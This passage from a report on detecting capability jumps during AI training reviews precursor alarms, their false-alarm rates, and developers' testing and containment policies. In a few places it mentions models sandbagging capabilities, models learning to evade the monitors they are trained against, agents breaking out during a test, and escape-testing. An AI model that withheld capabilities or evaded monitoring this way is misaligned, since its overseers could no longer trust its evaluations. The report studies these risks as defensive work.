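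Running the same probe on an untrained model, as Naidu and colleagues did, helps to rule this out. It is also useful to compare the probe with guesses based only on how common each answer is. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, made both comparisons for a 30-million-parameter model that learned to follow chains of relations between entities, with 40 possible answers. On questions that the model could not yet answer, a probe identified the correct answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both uniform guessing and an untrained model. Guessing from answer frequency, however, would have scored 4.8%. When Lam-Muir presented the questions as symbols instead of sentences, the probe scored 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained model and the frequency guess.

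Even a clear probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it can learn to combine faint traces, spread across thousands of activations, that the model's later layers ignore. Barez and colleagues also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as in the experiments on carries and attention.

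Lam-Muir describes another problem with tracking a probe's score over time. The probe uses only questions the model still gets wrong, and questions leave this group as the model learns to answer them. A change in the score might therefore reflect a change in the model's representations, or only a change in the remaining questions. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that would cover all 40 answers across several checkpoints, found none, and did not report a curve.

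In the same model, a flat score was a poor guide to how quickly further training would work. The model took 13,055 epochs to learn three-link questions written as sentences, and in that time it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-link test questions correctly. Once four-link questions were added to its training, it learned them in 8 epochs. Something learned in the long stage may have made the next one easier, but as Lam-Muir notes, behaviour alone cannot establish this.

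### When behaviour improves and the internal signal does not

An internal signal can also stay flat while a model gets better. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At each checkpoint, the researchers planted mistakes in the model's working and trained probes to detect these mistakes from its activations.

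The probes' score for the main type of mistake stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That variation was within the margin of error. The result was the same for two other types of mistake. Someone monitoring these scores would have seen no meaningful change, while an ordinary test showed a small improvement.

Bangera and Gupta argue that the training made the model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 94.5% at the start of training and 96.9% at the end. The test used only 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three more problems, but the high starting figure supports their explanation.

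The result covers one small model, one kind of task and a modest gain, and recognising arithmetic mistakes is only one of many things the training could have affected. The activations at the final answer did change, and a probe could use them to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, but it was close to chance at the intermediate steps. A monitor that used the final-answer activations would have detected the training, but this would not have shown whether the model had become better at mathematics.

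## Can an internal signal serve as a reliable alarm?

Several internal measures change before accuracy does, but that alone does not make them reliable alarms. RankMe, for example, collapsed just as early in a Pythia model that never learned a task as in one that did. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence for internal precursors is retrospective, as with the measures for modular addition, which researchers derived from a network that had already learned the task. A developer would have to detect the warning during training, before knowing the outcome.

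### How to score an alarm

Howe's preprint proposes judging such warnings by whether the monitor forecasts a fixed behavioural event. Howe at first dated the event to when a model reached half of its own best score, but in one set of Pythia checkpoints an unusual value late in training raised the best score and made the definition unreliable. The definition would also be useless during a run, because nobody knows the best score until the run is over. The later experiments use an absolute threshold instead.

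The monitor may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the event scores zero, and a run with an event but no alarm counts as a miss.

False alarms can be counted only on negative runs, where the capability never appears, and some of these runs are stronger evidence than others. In some, the capability might have appeared with more training, so an alarm may be correct. In others, the network learned a different structure that blocks the capability. An experimenter can also create negative runs, for example by removing the training data that the capability depends on.

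Howe accepts a rule only if it raises false alarms on at most 5% of negative runs, and requires at least five negative runs for setting the rule and at least five for testing it. Five is very few. One false alarm in five runs is a rate of 20%, so a rule tested on five runs passes only if it raises none, and a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would do that about a third of the time. For a blind test, the experimenter has to fix every threshold before the test runs exist, then score those runs once.

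Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) raise similar concerns about tipping points in other complex systems. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, they stress that a forecast needs a limited time horizon to be verifiable. A warning that a capability will appear eventually can never be proved wrong. They also stress the consequences of acting on a false alarm or missing a real event, which a lead time does not measure.

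### Three earlier signals

Some networks grok only with certain training settings, and finding those settings takes a long time. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a faster way to identify them from the first 400 training steps. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the training loss oscillated. The strength of these oscillations varied across the two settings in a pattern that resembled the one for validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

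In one run by Notsawo and colleagues, memorisation took under 300 steps and generalisation about 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would give about 6,600 steps of warning. But the evidence for the signal is a resemblance between two plots, and it includes no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. It also concerns only whether a network will generalise within 10,000 steps, not when. Notsawo and colleagues note that high learning rates increase oscillations without directly causing grokking. Since the settings differed from run to run, a record of which settings had previously led to generalisation might predict it just as well.

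*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derives warning signals, including a version of the physical quantity heat capacity, and applies them to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, the paper reports no lead time, false-alarm rate, calibration or comparison with simpler rules. The signals may be good, but readers can't judge how good without those results.

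Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs no answer key. A statistical model tries to describe the network's activations as several clusters of equal width. Its precision, β, is the inverse of the variance within each cluster, so β rises as the clusters narrow. The critical value is

β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. Below the critical value, all the cluster centres can sit stably at the same point. Above it, the clusters are too narrow to cover the data from one place, and the centres tend to move apart. Yang takes the crossing as the moment when the activations first have structure that the network could use.

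In 15 runs of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the crossing came within the first 60 steps. With the standard settings, it came at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. But the three runs without weight decay also crossed at about step 36, and they had not generalised when training stopped at step 50,000. They might have done so with more training, because runs with a weak weight decay of 0.1 needed about 147,000 steps.

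Even if those three runs would have generalised eventually, the crossing gives almost no information about when. Yang predicts the timing from the weight decay, using a formula where halving the weight decay makes the wait about 2.3 times as long. A developer knows the weight decay before training starts, so the alarm at step 37 adds very little.

Yang also tried the signal on an image model trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures. In two altered runs, the signal diverged from the normal run's at epoch 2, while clustering accuracy diverged only by epoch 10. The altered runs ended with accuracies of about 25% and about 70%, compared with about 55% for the normal run. Yang ran each condition once, chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and left the analysis of false positives to future work.

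### Induction heads and the head that comes first

The best-tested precursor is for the simple ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, a model with this ability predicts C.

Transformers can do this with two attention heads in different layers. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of C is marked with B. When the model reaches the second B, an *induction head* in a later layer attends to the position marked with B and makes the token there, C, more probable. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this because the induction head relies on marks made by an earlier layer.

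Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues (2022) in which induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, but the overall training loss showed only a small bump. When Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation, one-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that the ability depends on the previous-token step, so a head that performs this step is sensible to monitor.

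Howe checked seven sets of public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and in all of them the previous-token head formed before the copying ability. In the first OLMo model, for example, the head had formed by 8 billion tokens, and copying passed its threshold at 12 billion.

These checkpoints cannot show whether the head's timing predicts when a particular run will learn to copy, because all five Pythia models that Howe examined made the jump in copying described earlier at the same saved checkpoint. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) had already predicted when induction heads form from the batch size, the context length and statistics of the training text, and the five models shared the same batch size and context length. A forecast for individual runs has to account for differences between runs with the same settings.

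### Thirty runs with the same settings

The 30 two-layer models mentioned earlier meet this condition, because Howe varied only their random seeds. Their artificial language had simple rules for which token tends to follow which, and it included repeated passages. The distance between repeats varied, so a model could not succeed by copying from a fixed number of positions back. The event occurred when a model had an advantage of at least 2 nats on the second appearance of a sequence in two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

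All 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975. The rank correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995).

The rule based on training loss had a median lead of 50 steps, but Howe chose its threshold with hindsight, and even so it fired 25 steps late in the worst case. The models' copying also improved slightly before the jump, but this early improvement was unrelated to when the jump came (a correlation of −0.03).

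The events were close together, so someone who knew the range could have guessed step 6,525 for every run and been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor narrowed this to a window 300 steps wide, a clear improvement on an already fairly good guess.

Howe forecast that each event would occur 975 steps after the alarm, and used *split-conformal calibration* to set the window around that forecast. The forecast's errors on 15 of the runs determined how wide the window had to be to contain the event in 90% of new runs, assuming that new runs resemble old ones. The events in all 15 remaining runs fell inside the window, but this result is still compatible with a true coverage as low as 82%, at 95% confidence.

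Howe also trained 15 negative runs. Ten used the same language without repeated passages, so the models had no examples of copying to learn from, and five used models with only one layer. None of the 15 set off the alarm. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the ten runs without repeats and cause false alarms, but the scores peaked between 0.036 and 0.061. Outside a repeat, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one in this language. Attending to the previous token therefore didn't help in these ten runs, which made them an easy test.

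### Blind tests and the 84% rule

For the blind tests, Howe recorded each rule publicly before training the new models.

| Change from the original runs | Events inside the forecast window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, fewer repeats | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 negative runs |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 negative runs |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

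Howe revised the rule because the 975-step gap between alarm and event turned out not to be constant. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. With either change, the original window would typically close more than 1,000 steps before the event. The first two blind tests succeeded because they happened to leave the speed of learning roughly unchanged.

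The alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence. Across 80 runs, whose event times varied threefold, the median was 84.3%. Half of the runs were between 82.5% and 86.5%, and all were between 73.9% and 89.8%. The event therefore tends to come at about 1.19 times the alarm step. The revised window given earlier, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, roughly covers all 80 runs. In the blind test, the actual multiples were between 1.16 and 1.23.

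If this ratio held elsewhere, capabilities that take longer to appear would come with more warning. In a run that trains at a steady speed, a capability that appears on day 60 would set off the alarm around day 51, a little over nine days ahead. For one that appears on day 10, the alarm would come about a day and a half ahead.

The 84% figure also depends on where Howe put the threshold. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm earlier but could cause false alarms, because the harmless runs without repeats had already reached 0.061. Howe suggests that the ratio may be stable because different structures in the network compete for the same training signal, which might slow the whole process in proportion, but no experiment has tested this directly.

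### When the precursor has another use

In the language used for the trap runs, the next token depends partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even to a model that never learns to copy.

The alarm based on the earlier results gave a false warning in all ten runs where the models could not learn to copy. In each run, the previous-token score passed 0.10 between steps 650 and 4,400.

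The early improvement in copying was not a reliable alarm by itself, because it gave a brief false signal in two of ten runs where the model learned to copy. Howe's combined rule, fixed in advance, raised no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in this language or on the ten runs without repeats in the original language. In the ten runs where the model learned to copy, the rule ranked the events perfectly and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

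The repair makes the alarm partly behavioural. It cannot go off until the model's outputs have begun to change on a copying test, so it gives no warning of a change that has not yet affected behaviour. The internal signal makes a weak behavioural sign easier to interpret. Measuring that sign in nats requires token probabilities, so the monitor needs grey-box access as well as access to the attention heads.

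### What went wrong on 466 grokking runs

Howe developed the scoring method on 466 runs in which small networks learned modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. Some runs included interventions that moved the time of generalisation by up to a factor of 100. Under familiar conditions, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and raised no false alarms on structurally blocked runs.

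When Howe trained the same forecaster on ordinary digit-recognition runs and tested it on runs with interventions, its median lead fell to zero. It had avoided false alarms partly by using the overall size of the weights, which normally indicates how close a network is to generalising. The interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise, so the forecaster raised no alarm when these networks generalised.

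A simpler probe of the network's representations still worked after the change, with leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms where blocked networks looked similar to successful ones. Howe got a better result by combining a similar probe with a range of weight sizes that earlier experiments had shown to permit generalisation. This gave a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events, but it relied on existing knowledge of how weight size affects grokking. Such knowledge is unlikely to exist for a new capability.

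On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap on false alarms. Some of the blocked networks had built all the right structure but still could not generalise, and they showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before their events. Any threshold low enough to flag the successful networks in time would also flag these blocked ones.

A probe that needed no answer key seemed to give the best result, a lead of 34,200 steps on validation runs. But it then raised false alarms on fresh blocked runs, and Howe found that it had largely been detecting the experimental intervention rather than approaching generalisation. This is a reason to withhold judgement on the signals of Yang and of Hennick and Corlouer until somebody tests them the same way.

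### Do thresholds transfer?

The thresholds Howe fitted for grokking did not transfer between modular arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction. The previous-token threshold of 0.10 did better and still worked with a wider model, a new language and a new learning rate. But those tests all concerned the same ability in small transformers, while Howe's changed both the type of network and the task.

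The misbehaviour monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, described earlier, provides some evidence from larger models, with seven to nine billion parameters. It measures how far a model's activations have shifted along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and converts the shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers fitted this conversion separately for each model. On fine-tuning datasets not used for fitting, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

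A single number was not enough even there. Two runs of a Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full set of seven shifts distinguished the two runs. In Howe's trap language, too, the same internal reading went with different outcomes, and the solution was to measure more than one thing.

The meaning of the signal also changed with the training method. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a small set of added weights, and the size of the shift helped to show how far the misbehaviour had progressed. When they trained all the weights instead, the shift reached its full size by step 10 and no longer helped to track that progress. They advise that the signal may need to be recalibrated to stay reliable after a change in architecture, training method, training length or the model's initial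 behaviour.

### What zero false alarms in 33 runs supports

Howe's combined alarm raised no false alarms in 33 negative runs across all the language experiments. If the runs are independent and comparable, an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 8.7% would produce this result 5% of the time (0.913³³ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 9%, so the result does not by itself establish that the alarm meets the 5% cap. Establishing that at the same confidence would take 59 negative runs without a false alarm, and establishing a rate below 1% would take 299.

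The difference in false-alarm rate matters if few runs acquire the capability. Suppose one run in ten does, and the alarm catches all of them. About 55% of alarms would be correct with a false-alarm rate of 9%, compared with about 92% at a rate of 1%.

The 33 runs are also probably not comparable. They include one-layer models that could never have learned to copy, models that had no repeats to learn from, and the ten models in the trap language. The bare precursor also had a perfect record on the easier kinds but failed on every trap run. Zero false alarms in the ten trap runs alone is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. A different trap might defeat the combined alarm as well, and Howe notes that other kinds remain unexplored.

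### Has anyone repeated the result?

Howe's preprint has a single author, and its language training experiments cover one capability in small transformers, all run on one graphics card. The preregistration is a series of timestamped entries in the author's own public code repository. Readers can check that each rule came before its results, but no third party held the plans. The preprint does report many failed predictions, including most of the failures described here, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

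The closest thing to a replication is another single-author preprint, *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026). Dong estimated the ratio of the time when induction appears to the time when the previous-token head forms, and got 1.241 on five Pythia models. Dong then used this fixed ratio to predict when induction would appear in six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25%, and the median error was 5%. The error was 42.5% when Dong used 200 randomly chosen heads instead of the previous-token head.

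This is weaker support than it seems. Five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, and the Pythia models that Howe examined all made the jump between the same two checkpoints. Predicting the jump at the same point in training for every model might have worked nearly as well, and would be a tougher baseline than a random head. Every model in the test also acquired induction, so the test cannot measure false alarms.

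OLMo-1B, which differs from Pythia in architecture, training data and tokenizer, gave a ratio of 1.244. These differences make the result more informative, but it comes from only one model. Its similarity to Howe's figure of 1.19 is hard to interpret because each ratio depends on the thresholds that define the two events.

Dong presents the result as a counterexample to work by Lavie and colleagues, who concluded that this kind of emergence is intrinsically unpredictable, and by Baherwani and colleagues, who found that its timing depends randomly on a network's starting weights. The findings may conflict less than this suggests, because the timing could be random at the start of training and become predictable once the precursor has formed, which would fit Howe's 30 runs.

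No independent rerun of those 30 runs seems to exist yet, although the training code is public and the hardware is cheap.

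## What would an early-warning scheme for a frontier model need?

A warning is early enough only if it precedes the capability jump by more than the interval between checkpoints plus the time needed to test the model, interpret the results and decide what to do. The best-tested alarm so far, Howe's, went off about 84% of the way through the time small models took to learn to copy. Nobody has shown this pattern in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but the result gives a rough idea of what a scheme would have to achieve.

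### Fourteen days

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every week, takes three days to test it and four more to interpret the results and decide. If a precursor passes its alarm level just after a checkpoint, nobody can see it for seven days, and the decision comes 14 days after the precursor.

Suppose the precursor passes its alarm level on day 50 and the capability arrives at 1.19 times that, around day 59.5, giving a lead of 9.5 days. In the worst case, the developer sees the signal on day 57 and decides on day 64, more than four days too late. The decision comes in time only if the next checkpoint falls within 2.5 days after the precursor passes its alarm level, which happens a little over a third of the time.

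The developer could read the internal signal daily instead of weekly, and could pause training as soon as the alarm goes off so the model learns nothing more while people test it and deliberate. The table shows how far into a run the precursor would have to appear for the worst case to fit. The last column uses 1.11, the lower end of Howe's forecast window.

| Schedule | Days of training before the decision, worst case | Earliest workable day if the capability comes at 1.19 times | Earliest workable day at 1.11 times |
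|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly readings | 14 | 74 | 127 |
| Daily readings | 8 | 42 | 73 |
| Weekly readings, pause at the alarm | 7 | 37 | 64 |
| Daily readings, pause at the alarm | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Pausing helps a lot, but each false alarm then delays training by a week. A developer could tolerate one false alarm per run, but probably not ten.

Seven days for testing and deciding may also be optimistic. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this 25 days later, on 1 September, after more evidence and evaluations. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If testing and deciding took 25 days, the worst case with weekly readings would be 32 days, and under the 1.19 pattern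 the precursor would have to appear on day 168 or later. Announcement dates are a crude measure, since OpenAI may have begun testing earlier and might have worked faster under a deadline.

Developers also need time to put safeguards in place after deciding to use them. If better security takes a month to build, the warning has to come early enough to cover that month too, or training has to stay paused until the work is finished.

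### When developers test

The developers' own rules are hard to put into this calculation because few of them set a testing interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets no interval for testing capabilities during training. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also commits Anthropic to publishing a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those Anthropic has already analysed. These are deadlines for informing the public, and Anthropic may well test much more often.

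Earlier versions were more specific. In October 2024, Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, or every six months of improvements made after the main training. It had lengthened the second interval from three months because it found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing method because it thought the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure.

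The interval between tests has to be shorter than the buffer between the warning sign and the dangerous ability. Suppose the sign appears after one unit of compute and the ability after six. If tests are run at every fourfold increase in compute and the sign appears just after one of them, the next test comes at about four units, with a third of the compute needed to reach the ability still to run. If the ability instead appears after three units, it arrives before that test.

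Anthropic has also changed what it would do after a warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The July 2026 version commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

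One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, depends on detecting an acceleration. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both its forecast and the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Because the threshold includes expected progress, Anthropic can act on a forecast, which is important given that Epoch AI took about 20 months to report the near-doubling of 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

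Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, appears in the policy only as part of alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case on misalignment.

Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. During training, OpenAI also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. An ability that appears early in the research stage could still go unnoticed until the first review, unless a capability test finds it sooner.

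OpenAI partly makes up for this with containment. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, it restructured its research systems and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape, to check that the barriers hold. If they hold, a late warning is less dangerous, because a model that has become good at hacking without anyone noticing can't reach outside systems to attack them. But containment doesn't show when the model is safe to release.

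OpenAI's formal thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, comes closest to the calculation above. Its early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold, set to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The threshold would have to be lower still to also leave time for a decision. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They also leave a safety margin, whose size they choose, for errors such as weak elicitation.

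### Who can look inside

Only someone with access to a model's internals can run an alarm that monitors them, and outside evaluators often have just an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Access to the pipelines matters most here, since a warning about a finished model is too late to affect its training.

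A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

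The restriction on architecture could hinder an internal alarm. Howe's monitor reads particular attention heads in particular layers, so an evaluator who doesn't know how the layers are arranged would need Anthropic's staff to run it and pass on the readings. METR could then check the record of alarms, but could not easily check whether the monitor was reading the right heads.

Other evaluators have less access. Reuters describes three tiers, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review checks the company's reasoning after the testing is done.

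Gyges argued in September, before these terms were public, that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The right to publish without a veto answers part of the objection, but not the part about revocation. Independence would matter a great deal for an early-warning scheme, because most alarms will be ambiguous and a developer in the middle of an expensive run has a strong incentive to dismiss them as false.

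A legal requirement would address the risk that a developer revokes evaluators' access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones.

### Watching for misuse is a different job

Developers already monitor some internal signals routinely. OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that run on a model's activations at every token it generates and flag worrying cases for closer investigation. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute.

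A misuse classifier detects what a model is doing now, such as helping a user attack a server, so it doesn't give early warning of new capabilities. If a model suddenly becomes able to write working exploits, the classifier may go off the first time the model writes one, which is useful but gives no lead time. If nobody asks the model for an exploit during training, the classifier may have nothing to detect.

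An alarm for a coming capability is also harder to test than a misuse classifier. A developer can check a classifier against thousands of labelled conversations in an afternoon, but a whole training run provides only one example for testing the alarm.

### One run and nothing to compare it with

Howe acknowledges that the small-model results are hard to extend to a frontier run because most capabilities of concern, unlike copying, have no known precursor. For example, nobody can yet explain how a model becomes able to plan a long cyberattack, and there may be no single circuit responsible for that ability.

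A frontier developer trains a given model only once, so it can't measure how much the timing varies between runs. It also has no comparison run without a capability jump to show how often the scheme raises false alarms.

Howe suggests creating negative runs at whatever scale a developer's budget allows, for example by leaving out the relevant training data. If each of the 59 runs needed to confirm a false-alarm rate below 5% used 1% of the frontier run's compute, together they would use 59% of it. At 0.1% each they would use about 6%, which seems feasible, but a model that small might never learn the capability even with all the data. The absence of an alarm on the small model would then be very weak evidence about the large one.

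Broad abilities are also harder to block than copying. To stop a model from learning to write exploits, a developer might have to remove so much code from the training data that the training run would no longer resemble the one it is meant to represent.

Any calibration would also expire quickly, because developers change their training recipes between models, which is a large part of how models improve.

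Using the alarm could also make it less reliable. If a developer trains a model to keep an internal signal low, the model may learn to do the same computation in a form that the monitor can't read. Restarting runs after alarms can also let a dangerous model through, even without any training on the signal. Suppose an alarm misses 10% of the runs in which a dangerous capability is coming, and a developer responds to each alarm by adjusting the training recipe and starting again. If none of the adjustments removes the danger and the misses are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one run with no alarm, and the developer will keep the model from that run. A developer could guard against this by reserving some signals for evaluators to read only at the end.

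### The case for a wide margin

The simpler remedy is to act when a model passes an easier behavioural test, well before it reaches the dangerous threshold. At the rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026, the length of task that models can complete grows by only about 7% in 14 days. If evaluators worry about 16-hour tasks and act when a model can do four-hour ones, they have more than nine months to respond on that trend, or nearly five if the pace doubles.

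Almost all of this margin therefore protects against jumps and poor elicitation. The scheme would fail if one checkpoint gained more than a factor of four over the last, but it needs no theory of how the model works, and developers already run this kind of test. They could run a short version every week on the most important tasks, with repeated sampling and a little fine-tuning, and keep the full evaluation for checkpoints that do unusually well.

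With a safety margin, developers would take some precautions too early. A company that treats every model with a four-hour horizon as nearly dangerous will delay some harmless releases, while its competitors may not.

Barnett and Thiergart object more fundamentally that nobody can currently justify the size of the margin. In the safety plans they examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developers look for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. For some pairs the order is fairly safe to assume, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write code with a sophisticated hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities in a pair might arrive together if they share a cause, and that no method exists to predict how much compute separates them. Evaluators could earn trust by building a record of accurate forecasts,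 but there may not be many generations of models left before dangerous ones arrive.

That is a good argument against treating a margin as proof of safety, but a weaker one against having a margin, because a fourfold margin still gives more warning than none. It also applies at least as strongly to internal signals. A developer relying on an internal alarm would have to show that the precursor is necessary, that it appears early enough and that the monitor can detect it, all with far less experience than evaluators have with ordinary tests. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Developers could put an internal alarm through the same process, including their assumptions about its lead time and false-alarm rate.

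### What internal signals could add

Even a wide margin is too small if a model improves fast enough. If the length of task a model can complete doubled every two days during training, a fourfold margin would last four days, less than the week needed to test and decide. Adding test questions would barely help, as the earlier calculations showed. A signal that appears well before the steep part of the curve would be very useful, even if only moderately reliable, because the response could be as mild as testing every day for a while.

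An early-warning scheme would also need to handle a model that withholds a capability, since a behavioural margin assumes that the model is trying. Howe's combined alarm wouldn't help, because half of it is a behavioural test that the model could fail on purpose. Detecting a withheld capability would take a purely internal signal, but the internal precursor alone gave ten false alarms in ten trap runs.

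Spending on interpretability leaves less money for better tests. Barez and colleagues include this among the risks of interpretability, along with false confidence from a partial understanding of the model. A developer with no regular elicited testing should probably set that up first.

Some of the groundwork for internal signals takes little extra effort, though. Howe advises anyone monitoring a named capability to log the internal signal and a graded behavioural measure frequently, and regards a library of blocked runs as the most useful thing for developers to take from the small-model work. A developer could save activations on a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint of a run it is already doing. If a capability then jumped, researchers could search the record for signals that preceded it, set a threshold, and test it on the next model. Each frontier run would add only one result per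 capability, so even ten results could take years to collect. If nobody logs the activations during a run, they can be recovered only if its checkpoints survive.
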